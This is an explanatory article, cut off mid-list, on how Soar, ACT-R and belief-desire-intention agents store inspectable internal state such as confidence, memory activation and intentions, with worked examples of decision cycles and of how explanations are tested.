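# Cognitive architectures and explicit internal state: confidence, competence, affect and integrity in inspectable agents

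## What a cognitive architecture is and what makes a state explicit

A cognitive architecture is a fixed design for the memories, processes and decision cycle of an agent, which is a program or robot that perceives a situation and acts in it. The design stays the same from task to task, but the knowledge that a designer loads into it or that the agent learns varies. The two best-known examples are Soar and ACT-R. According to Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, ACT-R is mainly for modelling human behaviour and Soar is mainly for running general-purpose AI agents, though researchers have also used each for the other purpose.

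The word "architecture" comes from computer design, where fixed hardware runs whatever program is in memory. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) applied this idea to the mind in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*. They cautioned that the architecture alone does not determine behaviour, which also depends on a person's goal, task and knowledge. If the architecture worked perfectly, those three would be enough to predict what the person does. In people, the architecture's effects are visible mostly in its limitations, such as slow processing, memory errors and slips of the tongue. Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom (1996), in *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*, summarise this as "BEHAVIOR = ARCHITECTURE x CONTENT". Predicting such an agent's behaviour therefore requires knowing the contents of its memories as well as its architecture.

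In practice, architecture and content can be hard to separate. Rosie, an agent that runs on Soar, has a perceptual system that Soar lacks. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) found that publications often leave it unclear whether a capability belongs to the architecture or was custom-made for one application. A variable called "confidence" in a demonstration could be part of the architecture or specific to that demonstration.

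### One decision, step by step

Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, describe a one-armed robot that has to move the leftovers on a kitchen counter into the refrigerator. The robot's working memory is its short-term store, which holds the current situation and the current goals. In both Soar and ACT-R the contents are triples: a thing, a labelled property and a value. At the start they might be:

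- task1, goal, store leftovers
- dish1, location, counter
- fridge1, door, closed
- hand1, holding, nothing

The robot's skills sit in procedural memory as production rules, if-then rules that fire when their conditions match working memory. Four invented rules are enough for the opening move. They follow the pattern of a baseball pitcher that Lehman and colleagues model in Soar:

1. If the goal is to store leftovers and the refrigerator door is closed, propose opening the door.
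2. If the goal is to store leftovers, a dish is on the counter and the hand is empty, propose picking up the dish.
3. If working memory holds both proposals, prefer opening the door.
4. If opening the door is the selected action, send the command to the arm.

Rules 1 and 2 both match, so working memory holds two proposals. These make rule 3 match, which adds a preference for opening the door first, because a one-armed robot cannot open a door with its hand full. The architecture's decision procedure compares the preferences and selects opening the door. Rule 4 then fires, the arm moves, and perception changes the door's value from "closed" to "open". On the next pass, rule 1 no longer matches, so picking up the dish is the only proposal. Without rule 3, the robot's knowledge would have given it no basis for choosing between the two proposals, and architectures differ in how they handle that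 case.

The decision procedure handles proposals and preferences on any subject, so a designer could replace the kitchen rules with rules about tax forms without changing the procedure.

An agent's long-term memories include procedural, semantic and episodic memory. Semantic memory stores facts, such as that cooked rice spoils on a warm counter, and episodic memory stores what happened to the agent and in what order. Lehman and colleagues use a cup to explain how long-term memory differs from working memory. Long-term memory contains what can be true of cups in general, such as that they hold coffee or pencils, while working memory contains what the agent currently takes to be true of the cup in front of it. Long-term memories affect a decision through working memory. The rules in procedural memory match against the contents of working memory, and facts and episodes must be retrieved into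 it.

Learning changes the robot's procedural knowledge but not its memory systems, decision cycle or learning mechanism. In Laird and colleagues' story, the robot shuts the refrigerator after every dish and opens it again for the next. When its instructor says it needs to do better, it retrieves a trace of its behaviour from episodic memory, detects that it keeps returning to exactly the same situation, and learns to leave the door open while other dishes are waiting.

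### Where the programme came from

Production rules are older than artificial intelligence. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, trace them to the logician Emil Post, who in 1943 described logical systems as rules for turning one string of symbols into another. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, wanted a formalism for human problem solving and adapted the idea, so that a rule's condition could test an agent's goals and surroundings and its consequence could be an action. In 1972 he and Herbert Simon gave a thermostat as a small example. It has four rules:

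- Above 70° and below 72°, stop.
- Below 32°, call for repairs and turn on an electric heater.
- Below 70° with the furnace off, turn on the furnace.
- Above 72° with the furnace on, turn off the furnace.

At 20° with the furnace off, two of these rules match at once, and the rules alone do not determine which should act or in what order. A cognitive architecture provides, among other things, a general mechanism outside the rules for making that choice.

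Newell's larger ambition was a theory of the whole mind. Psychology had many well-tested regularities, such as Fitts's law, which predicts how long a person takes to move a pointer to a target. Newell called the many small theories that explained them microtheories, and complained that researchers developed each one without having to make it fit the others, although a single mind produces all the behaviour. In *Précis of Unified theories of cognition*, a summary of his 1990 book that the publisher later put online, Newell (2011) argues for theories that cover the full range of perception, thought and action. His candidate was Soar, which he had begun developing around 1980 with his students John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom.

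*Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) objects to this argument on the grounds that Newell had no adequate reply to the difficulties that beset the grand psychological theories of the 1930s, or to what it calls irrelevant specification. Irrelevant specification arises whenever a theory takes the form of a running program, because the programmer has to fix many details that the theory leaves open. The same objection applies to stored variables, since some express a claim about how the agent thinks and others exist because the code needed a value.

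Kotseruba and Tsotsos estimate that there are around three hundred cognitive architectures, though they acknowledge that no complete list exists. They found 195 in 17 surveys, catalogues and searches, and kept the 84 that had a working implementation, at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed papers. Of those, 49 were active in 2016. They also gathered more than 900 practical projects that used architectures on the list. They sort the designs into symbolic ones, which apply rules to symbols; emergent ones, which resemble neural networks; and hybrids of the two, which account for most of those begun after 2000.

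Researchers disagree about which systems count as cognitive architectures. According to the survey, Laird excludes general toolkits for building agents, including belief-desire-intention (BDI) frameworks, which store an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions as separate data structures. Other surveys use the term more loosely. The label matters little for the study of readable state, because BDI agents store such state either way.

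Interest among AI researchers has since declined. Sumers and colleagues attribute the decline to two limits: these systems work only in domains that logical predicates can describe, and they need many rules written in advance. Work in the tradition continues, however. The *Introduction* to Soar's manual dates the system's first use to 1983 and documents version 9.6.5.

### The Common Model of Cognition

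Builders of cognitive architectures worked separately for decades. In 2017 three of them, Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom, published a "Standard Model of the Mind" based on what ACT-R, Soar and a newer architecture called Sigma had in common. Researchers now call it the Common Model of Cognition. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) describes it as an "evolving community consensus" about what an architecture needs for humanlike cognition.

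The model has working memory at the centre, with procedural memory, declarative memory (facts and experiences together), perception and motor control around it. Procedural memory has direct access to everything in working memory. Declarative memory, perception and motor control each have a buffer, a reserved area of working memory where they receive requests from procedural memory and return results. Sixteen assumptions govern how the parts operate. For example, the modules run in parallel, but behaviour is sequential, with one action selected per cycle. A cycle takes about 50 milliseconds in humans. Planning has no module of its own and has to arise from a long run of ordinary cycles, as the robot's second attempt at the leftovers did.

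The model also distinguishes an agent's data from metadata, which are numbers about the data, such as how recently the agent used a fact. Laird writes that ACT-R and Soar have a "wall" between the two. The architecture uses metadata to decide which memory to retrieve or which action to select, but the agent's own rules cannot test them. For example, the rules cannot test a memory's activation, a number that reflects how recently and how often the agent has used it.

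The original model omitted most of the internal state an inspector might want to read. Its working memory covered the agent's current goals and the state of the task, but not how well the agent's thinking was going. Laird and colleagues now propose adding "process-state" buffers, in which each module would report success or failure and possibly its confidence in a result, or a feeling that an answer exists although retrieval has not produced it. The model also omitted emotion, which *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (2024) tries to add. According to USC ICT's *2017 Symposium* page, written for a meeting about the model, these omissions don't necessarily mean the topics are unimportant, because often researchers had simply not yet agreed on them.

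Bello and Bringsjord are more critical in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*. They see a "glaring omission" in the model and question the standard of evidence behind the claim that architectures have converged. The history of the architectures gives the second criticism some support. Laird and Rosenbloom both worked on Soar from its beginning, and Rosenbloom later worked on Sigma, so agreement among the three architectures is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected teams would be. The Common Model is probably best understood as a shared vocabulary for one family of designs. It does not establish that minds, or capable agents in general, must have this form.

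### Explicit state

The robot's entry "fridge1, door, closed" is an example of explicit state, which is a variable whose name and meaning the designer has set, stored where a person or program can read it while the agent runs. An engineer can stop the robot mid-task and check whether the entry lists the door as open.

Neural networks lack this kind of explicit state. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights, and whatever the network registers about a refrigerator door is a pattern across its internal values, called a learned representation. Nobody named the pattern or chose where to put it, so an analyst has to find it, propose what it represents and defend that interpretation against others. Sumers and colleagues contrast the "human-legible rules" of production systems with the billions of "uninterpretable parameters" of a language model. "Uninterpretable" is too strong,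 because analysts can recover some properties with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal values. But analysts have to infer those properties from a probe's output, whereas they can read explicit state directly.

However, the name a designer gives a variable can misdescribe it. Laird explains that, apart from a small set of built-in symbols, these architectures respond to the form of the data and not to its content. If an engineer replaced "door" with "x17" in every rule and perceptual input, the robot would behave exactly as before. On Laird's account, the meaning of an entry comes from how the agent derives it from perception, how it connects to other entries, and how the agent uses it to reason and act. The name is accurate only if these match what an English reader would expect from it.

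So for any stored variable, whatever its name, there are three things to find out:

- Can an observer read it directly?
- Do the agent's decisions depend on it?
- Does it track what its name says?

Newell and Simon's thermostat, with one addition, shows how these can differ. Suppose its memory also stores a number between 0 and 1 called "confidence", which the designer intends as the probability that the thermometer is within one degree of the true room temperature. When confidence is below 0.5, a fifth rule overrides the other four, and the thermostat leaves the furnace alone and takes a new reading.

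The number is easy to read here because it is stored in memory under its own name. It would be harder to read if the thermometer's own chip scored the reliability of each measurement and silently discarded the bad ones. A quantity much like confidence would then affect the furnace without appearing in the thermostat's memory. In intermediate cases, whether a state can be read depends on who is reading it. Memory activation, for example, is a number inside a running program that an engineer with access to the program could inspect, but the agent's own rules could not.

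If the fifth rule is deleted, the display still shows a confidence of 0.9 or 0.2, but no decision depends on it. This might well be hard to see in the logs, because a faulty thermometer could both lower the number and make the furnace switch erratically, so that low confidence and odd behaviour would appear together even though neither caused the other. A more reliable test is to overwrite the number, keep everything else fixed and see whether the furnace behaves differently. But even with the fifth rule restored, changing the number from 0.9 to 0.6 has no effect, because both values are above the threshold, and changing it from 0.9 to 0.3 doesn't affect the furnace at 71°, where the thermostat would have left it alone anyway. An inspector who tried only those two changes would wrongly conclude that the variable was unused.

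A variable called confidence may not measure how likely a reading is to be accurate. Suppose the thermostat computes confidence from how closely the last ten readings agree, and someone puts a lamp next to the thermometer. The room is at 66°, but the thermometer reads 74° ten times in a row, so confidence rises towards 1. The furnace turns off and the room gets colder. The variable tracks the thermometer's consistency, which usually goes along with accuracy but doesn't in this room. Reading the thermostat's memory would not reveal the error. Finding it takes a second thermometer and a count of how many readings were within a degree of the true temperature on 100 occasions when confidence was 0.9. About 90 would justify the name. If only 60 were that close, confidence would be 30 percentage points too high, and the fifth rule would let through many readings it is meant to stop.

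The thermostat beside the lamp has a variable that anyone can read and that controls the furnace, but its value is wrong. The thermostat without a fifth rule could have an accurate number that controls nothing. A householder could still use that number to decide whether to trust the display, but not to predict when the furnace will come on.

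## Soar and ACT-R: what can be read while the agent decides

Soar and ACT-R share most of their parts, but they differ a good deal in how much of a decision an observer can follow. If an engineer deletes the kitchen robot's rule 3, which prefers opening the refrigerator to picking up a dish, the robot has two proposals and nothing that ranks them. A robot running on Soar stops, and its working memory gains entries that record a tie between the two named actions. ACT-R instead compares two numbers, carries out the action with the higher one and leaves no entry showing that there was a choice.

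### Soar's decision cycle

Soar's unit of action is the operator. An operator can act on the world, for example by turning a robot, or change only the agent's own memory, for example by adding two numbers. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, contrasts this with rule systems in which each cycle picks a single rule and fires it. In Soar, some rules propose operators, others evaluate them and others apply them, and within a phase every rule whose conditions match fires in parallel. One cycle runs as follows:

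1. Input: new data from perception, and anything the agent has retrieved from long-term memory, enter working memory.
2. Elaboration: rules add conclusions that follow from what is already there. In Laird's example, a rule marks an object as close enough to pick up if it is within eight inches, so that other rules can test the mark and ignore the distance.
3. Proposal: rules put forward operators that suit the situation.
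4. Evaluation: further rules compare the proposed operators and create preferences, such as "O1 is better than O2" or "reject O2".
5. Decision: a fixed procedure works through the preferences and selects one operator.
6. Application: rules for the selected operator change working memory.
7. Output: any commands in the motor buffer go to the body.

Steps 2 to 4 overlap because a rule fires as soon as its conditions match. Soar moves on to the decision only when no rule has anything left to add or withdraw.

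What a rule adds in steps 2 to 4 lasts only while the rule's conditions hold. If an obstacle rolls in front of a robot, its proposal to move forward disappears. The effects of applying an operator stay until something removes them. An elaboration therefore can't fall out of date relative to the rest of working memory, but an operator's effect can. If the robot's own rules wrote "door, open" after the arm moved, and a person then shut the door, the entry would still read "open" until another rule corrected it.

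The decision procedure applies the preferences in a fixed order, which Soar's manual sets out in eight steps. If rules require exactly one operator and don't also prohibit it, Soar selects that operator. Otherwise the procedure collects every operator that rules have proposed, drops the prohibited and rejected ones, and then drops any that is worse than another candidate. If some of the remaining operators have a "best" preference, it keeps only those. It then drops any with a "worst" preference, unless they all have one. If several operators remain and rules have marked them as indifferent, Soar picks one, by default at random. An operator that is better than a "best" operator therefore beats it, which the manual describes as counter-intuitive.

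A Soar agent's own rules can read only part of the state involved in a decision. The proposed operators and the selected operator appear in working memory, but the preferences that rank the proposals are in a separate memory that rules can't test. An engineer debugging the agent can print those preferences.

### Impasses and substates

Soar reaches an impasse when the procedure can't choose an operator, or when the agent has selected one but has no rules for carrying it out. Laird distinguishes three types of impasse.

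| Impasse | What has happened | What would resolve it | What Soar can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State no-change | No rule proposes an operator | New proposals | A proposal rule |
| Operator tie or conflict | Rules propose several operators, and the preferences are too few or contradict each other | More preferences | An evaluation rule |
| Operator no-change | The same operator stays selected from cycle to cycle | The steps that carry it out | An application rule |

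The manual also describes a constraint failure, which arises when rules require two operators at once, or require and prohibit the same one.

When Soar reaches an impasse, it creates a substate, a new area of working memory linked to the state where the problem arose. The substate records the type of impasse, and the agent selects and applies operators inside it using the same cycle as before. If the agent's knowledge runs out there too, Soar creates another substate below the first, so a hard problem can produce a stack of them. Only the top state has perception and motor buffers, so every command to the body must pass through it, and an inspector can watch for actions in one place.

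Substates also let Soar carry out a large action as a series of small ones. If a cleaning robot selects "fetch" and no rule implements fetching, an operator no-change impasse creates a substate where other rules can propose finding the object, going to it, picking it up and coming back. An observer can read the agent's current activity at several levels at once, from "clean the room" down to "close the gripper".

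But an impasse doesn't always mean that the agent lacks knowledge. Operator no-change also arises when the arm is still moving and the agent should wait. An agent can also choose without an impasse when it doesn't know what to do, because a programmer can prevent ties by marking every operator as indifferent, which makes Soar choose at random. Soar's *Part V*, a tutorial chapter on planning and learning, advises using that preference only when the agent knows that neither option is better, not when it doesn't know which one is. The decision procedure doesn't enforce this, so an inspector has to look at how the programmer used the preference.

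### A tie, entry by entry

The robot with the missing rule makes a good example. Its top state, S1, contains the facts about the kitchen. After the proposal step it also contains two candidate operators:

- S1, operator, O1 (proposed)
- O1, name, open-door
- S1, operator, O2 (proposed)
- O2, name, pick-up-dish

No rule has ranked the two or marked them as indifferent, so they both pass through every filter and the procedure ends in a tie. Soar creates a substate, S2:

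- S2, superstate, S1
- S2, impasse, tie
- S2, choices, multiple
- S2, item, O1
- S2, item, O2

An observer can now tell that the robot is stuck and which two actions it can't choose between. The robot's rules can read these entries too.

Soar comes with a general set of rules for ties, which the tutorial explains. They propose an operator called evaluate-operator for each tied item. Since the order rarely matters, they mark these proposals as indifferent. Suppose that picking up the dish comes first:

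- S2, operator, O3
- O3, name, evaluate-operator
- S2, evaluation, E1
- E1, operator, O2

The evaluation, E1, has no value yet. No rule can supply one directly, so the robot reaches a second impasse, an operator no-change, and Soar creates a third state, S3. Rules copy the kitchen into S3 and apply a copy of the pick-up operator to it. The real arm stays still, so the designer must have written rules that predict the result of picking up a dish. S3 now contains an imagined kitchen:

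- hand2, holding, dish2
- fridge2, door, closed

Suppose the designer has also written a rule that counts a full hand and a closed door as a failure. That rule matches, and the evaluation receives a value:

- E1, symbolic-value, failure

The general rules turn the failure into a preference to reject O2. Only one candidate remains in the top state, so the robot has no need to evaluate opening the door. The procedure selects it:

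- S1, operator, O1 (selected)

Soar then removes S2, S3 and everything in them.

While S3 existed in this trace, working memory contained both "hand1, holding, nothing" and "hand2, holding, dish2". A monitor that searched for the word "holding" would have found that the robot both was and wasn't holding a dish. Only the link from each entry to its state shows which one is real. The tutorial shows how a designer can fail to keep the imagined and real states separate. In a puzzle about filling jugs with water, copying only the top level of the description leaves the imagined state pointing to the original jugs, so filling a jug in the imagined state also fills it in the real one.

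The deliberation is also short-lived. Soar's episodic memory saves a snapshot at the end of each decision. Laird explains in his comparison of the two architectures that the snapshot includes the top state but not the substates. The robot could later use the snapshot to recall that it opened the door while a dish was waiting, but not that it had considered picking up the dish first and rejected the idea. An inspector who wants a record of that deliberation has to log it while the substate exists.

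### How the result becomes a rule

If learning is on, the robot won't go through this again. Whenever a substate produces a result, a mechanism called chunking builds a new rule from it. The result here is the preference to reject picking up the dish. Chunking starts from the rule that created the preference and looks at the working memory entries that matched it. Entries linked to the top state become conditions of the new rule. Entries that existed only in the substate don't, and chunking traces each of those back to the rule that created it, looks at what that rule matched, and continues until only entries from the top state are left. It also replaces the names of particular objects with variables. For the robot, the outcome would be roughly this:

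Reject a proposal to pick up a dish if the goal is to store leftovers, the refrigerator door is closed and the hand is empty.

Soar can use the rule immediately. The next time the robot faces a waiting dish and a closed door, both proposals appear, the new rule rejects one, and the decision procedure selects opening the door without an impasse. In Laird's terms, chunking turns slow, sequential reasoning into rules that fire in parallel.

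However, learning leaves less for an observer to read during the decision. Working memory contained a tie, an imagined kitchen and a failure the first time, but contains two proposals and a selection the second time. The reason for the choice is now in a rule in long-term memory, which an engineer can print but the agent can't read. The rule contains the conditions under which the earlier reasoning came out as it did, but not the reason a full hand in front of a closed door is a problem.

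Soar also learns from reward. Some evaluation rules produce a number, the reward the agent expects from an operator, and the architecture adjusts that number after each outcome. (An experimental version derives some of its reward from appraisals, the evaluations of events used in models of emotion.) These numbers affect the choice of operator only if the other preferences don't settle it. Laird sees this as a safety advantage, because a designer can write rules that always avoid collisions and leave only the open cases to learning. Chunking doesn't build rules from substates whose decisions depended on these numbers, because the same reasoning might produce a different result next time.

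### ACT-R: one chunk per buffer, one rule at a time

In ACT-R, "chunk" has a different meaning and refers to a unit of data with a name and a set of labelled slots, each holding a value. A fact about food might be a chunk called rice-fact, with "rice" in a slot for the food and "refrigerator" in a slot for where to keep it.

Soar's working memory can grow without limit, whereas ACT-R's consists of a fixed set of buffers. A typical agent has a buffer for its goal, one for retrieved facts, one for intermediate results, and others for perception and movement. Each holds one chunk at a time, and rules can test only what is in the buffers. At some moment in the kitchen the whole of it might be:

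- goal: store leftovers, current food rice
- vision: refrigerator, door closed
- retrieval: empty, status busy
- hand: holding nothing

The module itself sets the status entry. Rules can test it to see whether a retrieval is under way, has succeeded or has failed, but they can't change it.

ACT-R's buffers are easier to read than a stack of Soar states, but they no longer hold much of the agent's recent thinking. When a buffer clears, its chunk moves into declarative memory. Laird notes that the small working memory makes ACT-R agents rely heavily on declarative memory for intermediate results. To use one of these results later, the agent has to retrieve it, and the retrieval may fail.

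On each cycle, ACT-R fires one of the rules that match its buffers. That rule can change a buffer, request a fact from memory or start a movement. ACT-R uses numerical values to choose both which rule to fire and which fact to retrieve. It has no substates, and it doesn't record in any buffer how it chose the rule.

### The numbers behind a retrieval

Suppose a rule asks declarative memory where to keep rice. Whether rice-fact comes back depends on its activation, and the main part of that is the base-level activation, B, which ACT-R computes from the times of the fact's past uses:

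B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d))

Each t is the number of seconds since one past use, and d is the decay rate, which modellers normally set to 0.5. Suppose the robot has used rice-fact three times, 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds ago. With a decay rate of 0.5, the three uses contribute 0.316, 0.100 and 0.032. The sum is 0.448, and its natural logarithm is about −0.80. The latest use supplies about 70% of the sum.

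To get the total activation, A, ACT-R adds a boost from related items in the buffers, subtracts a penalty if the fact matches the request only partly, and adds random noise. It retrieves the fact if the total is above a threshold, τ. Where s sets the amount of noise and A is the activation before the noise, the probability of retrieval is:

P(retrieval) = 1 / (1 + e^((τ − A)/s))

If rice-fact gets no boost and no penalty, A is −0.80. With a threshold of 0 and noise of 0.4, the exponent is about 2, and the probability of retrieval is about 12%. The retrieval buffer would show a failure about seven times out of eight, even though the fact is in memory and correct.

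Activation also sets how long a successful retrieval takes:

retrieval time = F × e^(−A)

F is a scaling constant, and A here includes the noise. Raising the activation by 0.69 halves the time.

### The numbers behind a choice of rule

Each rule has a number too, called its utility. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* is a recent review that covers both architectures. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes utility as separating whether a rule can logically apply from how desirable its results are likely to be. When a reward arrives, ACT-R updates every rule that has fired since the last one:

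new utility = old utility + α × (R − old utility)

Here α is the learning rate, and R is the reward minus the time between the rule's firing and the reward, so rules that fired closer to the reward get more credit. Suppose the rules for opening the door and picking up a dish both have a utility of 5. The robot opens the door and receives a reward of 10 two seconds later. R is then 8, and with a learning rate of 0.2, the utility of opening the door rises to 5.6.

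The next time both rules match, ACT-R adds noise to each utility and fires the rule with the higher total. The probability of choosing rule i is approximately:

P(i) = e^(Uᵢ/(√2 s)) / (sum of e^(Uⱼ/(√2 s)) over all matching rules j)

With noise of 0.5 and utilities of 5.6 and 5, the robot chooses the door about 70% of the time. The other 30% of the time, it picks up the dish and ends up at a closed door with its hand full. The buffers look the same beforehand in both cases, so an observer who knew every chunk and every rule, but not the utilities, could predict only that the robot would do one or the other.

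ACT-R also learns new rules by merging two that fired in succession. A merged rule starts with a low utility, which rises each time the agent relearns the rule, so it replaces the original pair only gradually. In Soar, a learned rule takes effect at once. After a single lesson, an inspector can find the change in a Soar agent by listing its new rules, whereas a new rule in ACT-R may not yet affect what the agent does.

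### What the agent can read and what the experimenter can read

Activation and utility are both metadata, which Laird describes as inaccessible to the agent. The agent can read its symbols, but only the experimenter can read the numbers that determine which symbols it gets and which rule it follows. Soar has such numbers too, since its semantic memory uses base-level activation, an idea taken from ACT-R.

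The separation is only partial. Laird points out that an agent can learn about its metadata indirectly, for instance by timing its own retrievals. By the equation above, a slow retrieval suggests low activation. An agent can also raise a fact's activation by rehearsing the fact, even though it can't read the activation value. If the robot used rice-fact once more, then one second later the base-level activation would be about 0.36 and the chance of retrieval about 71%. The process-state buffers that Laird and colleagues propose would give an agent more information about how its processing is going.

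In one respect, the numbers are easier for an experimenter to interpret than the symbols. Laird observes that the architecture fixes the meaning of metadata, whereas the meaning of an agent's data can change as the agent learns. But someone can still misname a well-defined number, as the designer of the thermostat did. Calling the −0.80 for rice-fact "confidence" would be a similar mistake, because it doesn't indicate whether rice belongs in the refrigerator.

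### Simulated pilots that explain their decisions

TacAir-Soar, a Soar program with more than 5,000 rules that flew simulated military aircraft, was an early test of what readable state is good for. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that the program ran for 48 hours without a break during a 1997 exercise called the Synthetic Theater of War and flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft. Simulated pilots are useful for training and for trying out tactics only if they behave as real pilots would and for the right reasons, which are hard to check by watching the aircraft.

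*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a system that let these pilots answer questions after a mission. A user could pick a statement from the mission summary, such as "I started using my weapons", and ask why the pilot had done so.

An obvious approach would be to look up the rule that fired, but Soar agents can't read their own rules. Johnson explains that Soar's designers chose this limit deliberately, to reflect how hard people find it to introspect on their own memory. So Debrief ran experiments instead:

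1. During the mission, it recorded each important decision and what had changed in working memory since the last one.
2. When a user asked about a decision, it rebuilt the situation from that record.
3. It disconnected the pilot from the flight simulator and ran the decision again, to check that the pilot would still make the same choice.
4. It removed one fact from the situation and ran the decision again. If the pilot now chose differently, the fact had mattered. It then put the fact back and tried the next one.

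In the weapons case, Debrief needed seven of these modified runs, two to establish that the enemy aircraft mattered and five to find which facts about it did. The pilot had fired because, among other things, the aircraft was known to be hostile, the rules of engagement permitted an attack and the pilot had already chosen an intercept path. Debrief could also report that the pilot would have flown towards the target in slightly different circumstances. When a user asked why the pilot believed that the rules of engagement permitted an attack, Debrief answered that the pilot had identified the aircraft electronically and that a surveillance plane had confirmed it.

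This is the overwriting test from the thermostat example, applied to a much larger program. It was practical because the pilot's situation consisted of separate, named entries that a program could delete one at a time.

The method misses some causes, though. Johnson acknowledges that Debrief may not detect when a pilot acted because something was absent. Programmers could work around this by storing an explicit value such as "unknown". Removing facts one at a time also fails when two facts are each sufficient. If a radar reading and a radio message would each have convinced the pilot that an aircraft was hostile, removing either one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. The replay also uses the agent as it is when the question is asked, so if the pilot has learned new rules since the mission, the result describes a slightly different agent from the one that made the decision.

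Debrief had more than 1,700 rules, and a typical session added between 500 and 1,000 learned ones. It could describe or explain 66 types of event. Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve tried it, and Johnson reports that they found the explanations extremely helpful for checking the agent's behaviour and building confidence in it. The pilots often wanted to ask about the agent's beliefs as well as its actions, so he added that type of question. But these trials were meant to improve the system, and he gives no scores. They don't establish whether pilots who read the explanations could predict the agent's next decision, or spot a faulty agent, better than pilots who had only watched it fly. They also didn't measure whether the pilots' confidence rose for good agents and fell for bad ones, as it must to be useful.

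### Comparing ACT-R with the brain

Since ACT-R's main purpose is to model people, researchers can test its state against human data. They assign each buffer to a brain region and write an ACT-R model of some task, such as solving an equation. Running the model shows when each module is busy. Researchers can then use a brain scanner to measure the BOLD signal, a slow change in blood oxygen that follows activity in a region. If the model is right, a region whose module is busy for longer should show a larger response, and one whose module starts later should peak later.

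*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), which discusses ACT-R while proposing a different architecture, describes the outcome as a strong commitment to biology. Once researchers choose a model of the task and the brain regions, ACT-R predicts the relative timing of the peaks and the relative size of the responses across conditions with no free parameters. Researchers still estimate the parameters that set the shape of each region's response.

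That is more than most theories of thinking attempt, but the condition about settling on a model matters. Irrelevant specification, the objection to Newell's programme, applies here too, because a count of free parameters leaves out the choices a researcher makes in writing the rules. The comparison also covers only when modules are busy and for how long, so retrievals of "rice, refrigerator" and "rice, cupboard" that took equally long would lead to the same prediction. A good fit would therefore support ACT-R's division of the mind into modules and the timing it gives them. It wouldn't show that a person's memory contains the model's particular chunks, and it has no bearing on whether a robot built in ACT-R acts on the chunks an inspector reads.

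### When there are too many rules to understand

Each rule in these systems is short enough for a programmer to read, but that doesn't mean anyone can understand thousands of them together. In a typical run, TacAir-Soar fired more than 6,000 rules. Johnson notes that explanations based on lists of fired rules, or on paraphrases of them, tend to fail because they contain too much detail about the program and too little about the subject or the designers' reasons for building the system as they did. Learning makes the problem worse. He cites work showing that Soar can run with hundreds of thousands of learned rules, far more than a person could review.

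Small sets of rules can cause trouble too, because a fault may lie in how they combine. The tutorial has an example from a well-known puzzle, in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a small boat. If cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on a bank, the attempt fails. Suppose two of each are on the right bank with the boat. Taking one missionary across alone would leave one missionary with two cannibals, so the agent tries that in a substate, sees the failure and learns a rule:

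If the boat is on the right bank with two missionaries and two cannibals, reject any operator that moves one missionary to the left.

The rule is easy to read and sounds sensible, but it also rejects taking one missionary and one cannibal, a safe move on the way to the solution. With this rule in memory, the agent can get stuck and never solve the puzzle. The error comes from a different rule, which moves passengers. The moving rule handles missionaries and cannibals separately, so when the agent moved a missionary alone, the rule never tested that no cannibal was coming along. Chunking builds conditions only from what the reasoning tested, so the learned rule lacks that condition. Having the moving rule also test how many types of passenger are in the boat fixes this. A reviewer who read the rules one at a time could easily have approved both.

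Laird reports that the developers have since rewritten chunking so that it produces rules that are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate and no more general than that reasoning justifies. This should prevent some errors like the missionary one, but the rules can still be wrong if the reasoning is wrong. The tutorial then adds a rule of thumb that the agent should prefer states with more people already across. This speeds up the search when learning is off but makes performance worse when learning is on, because the agent turns the rule of thumb's mistakes into permanent rules along with its successes.

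So the objection is right about reading the rules, but it is weaker against reading the state, because a single decision usually depends on far fewer facts than the agent has rules. Debrief needed only seven modified runs to find what mattered about the enemy aircraft, however many rules were involved in the decision. But those runs all concerned one situation that had already occurred. To predict what the agent would do in a new situation, an inspector would have to run it in that situation or work out how its thousands of rules would combine.

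## Agents built on beliefs, desires and intentions

A Soar agent's working memory contains the operator it has selected, but usually not what it will do afterwards. A belief-desire-intention agent keeps a set of intentions, which are plans it has started but not finished, and an engineer can read each one's remaining steps. Researchers have built a program that runs some of these agents through every combination of inputs their designers allow for, so an inspector doesn't have to predict by hand how an agent's plans will combine.

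### Intention as commitment

The design comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who wrote in the 1980s about how people with limited time make decisions. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff summarise his view that an intention is a partial plan the agent is committed to carrying out, with a role in reasoning that beliefs and desires don't have. Most philosophers had reduced intentions to beliefs and desires, so that intending to take the train amounted to wanting to get to London and believing that the train goes there. Rao and Georgeff turned Bratman's account into a design for software.

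Someone can want both to go hiking on Saturday and to go to a concert that afternoon, but she can't sensibly intend both. Once she intends to hike, she has to work out how, by finding her boots and a train. If a friend offers her a concert ticket, she turns it down because it clashes with her plan, without comparing the two options again. If the train is cancelled, she looks for a bus. Bratman describes these as three roles of intention, and *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) presents a logic that accounts for them. The logic defines how committed an agent is by the conditions under which it may drop a goal.

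The hiker saves effort by turning down the ticket without comparing her options again. An agent that reconsidered all its options whenever anything changed might never finish a plan. But the hiker may miss a concert she would have enjoyed more than the hike.

By the mid-1990s, researchers had both logical theories of such agents and working programs, but Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, observed that the two had developed with little or no connection, and set out to join them. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) summarises their model as four kinds of data:

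- Beliefs describe the agent and its surroundings. They may be incomplete or wrong, and the agent updates them by perceiving, by reasoning and by exchanging messages with other agents.
- Desires, or goals, are what the agent wants to bring about.
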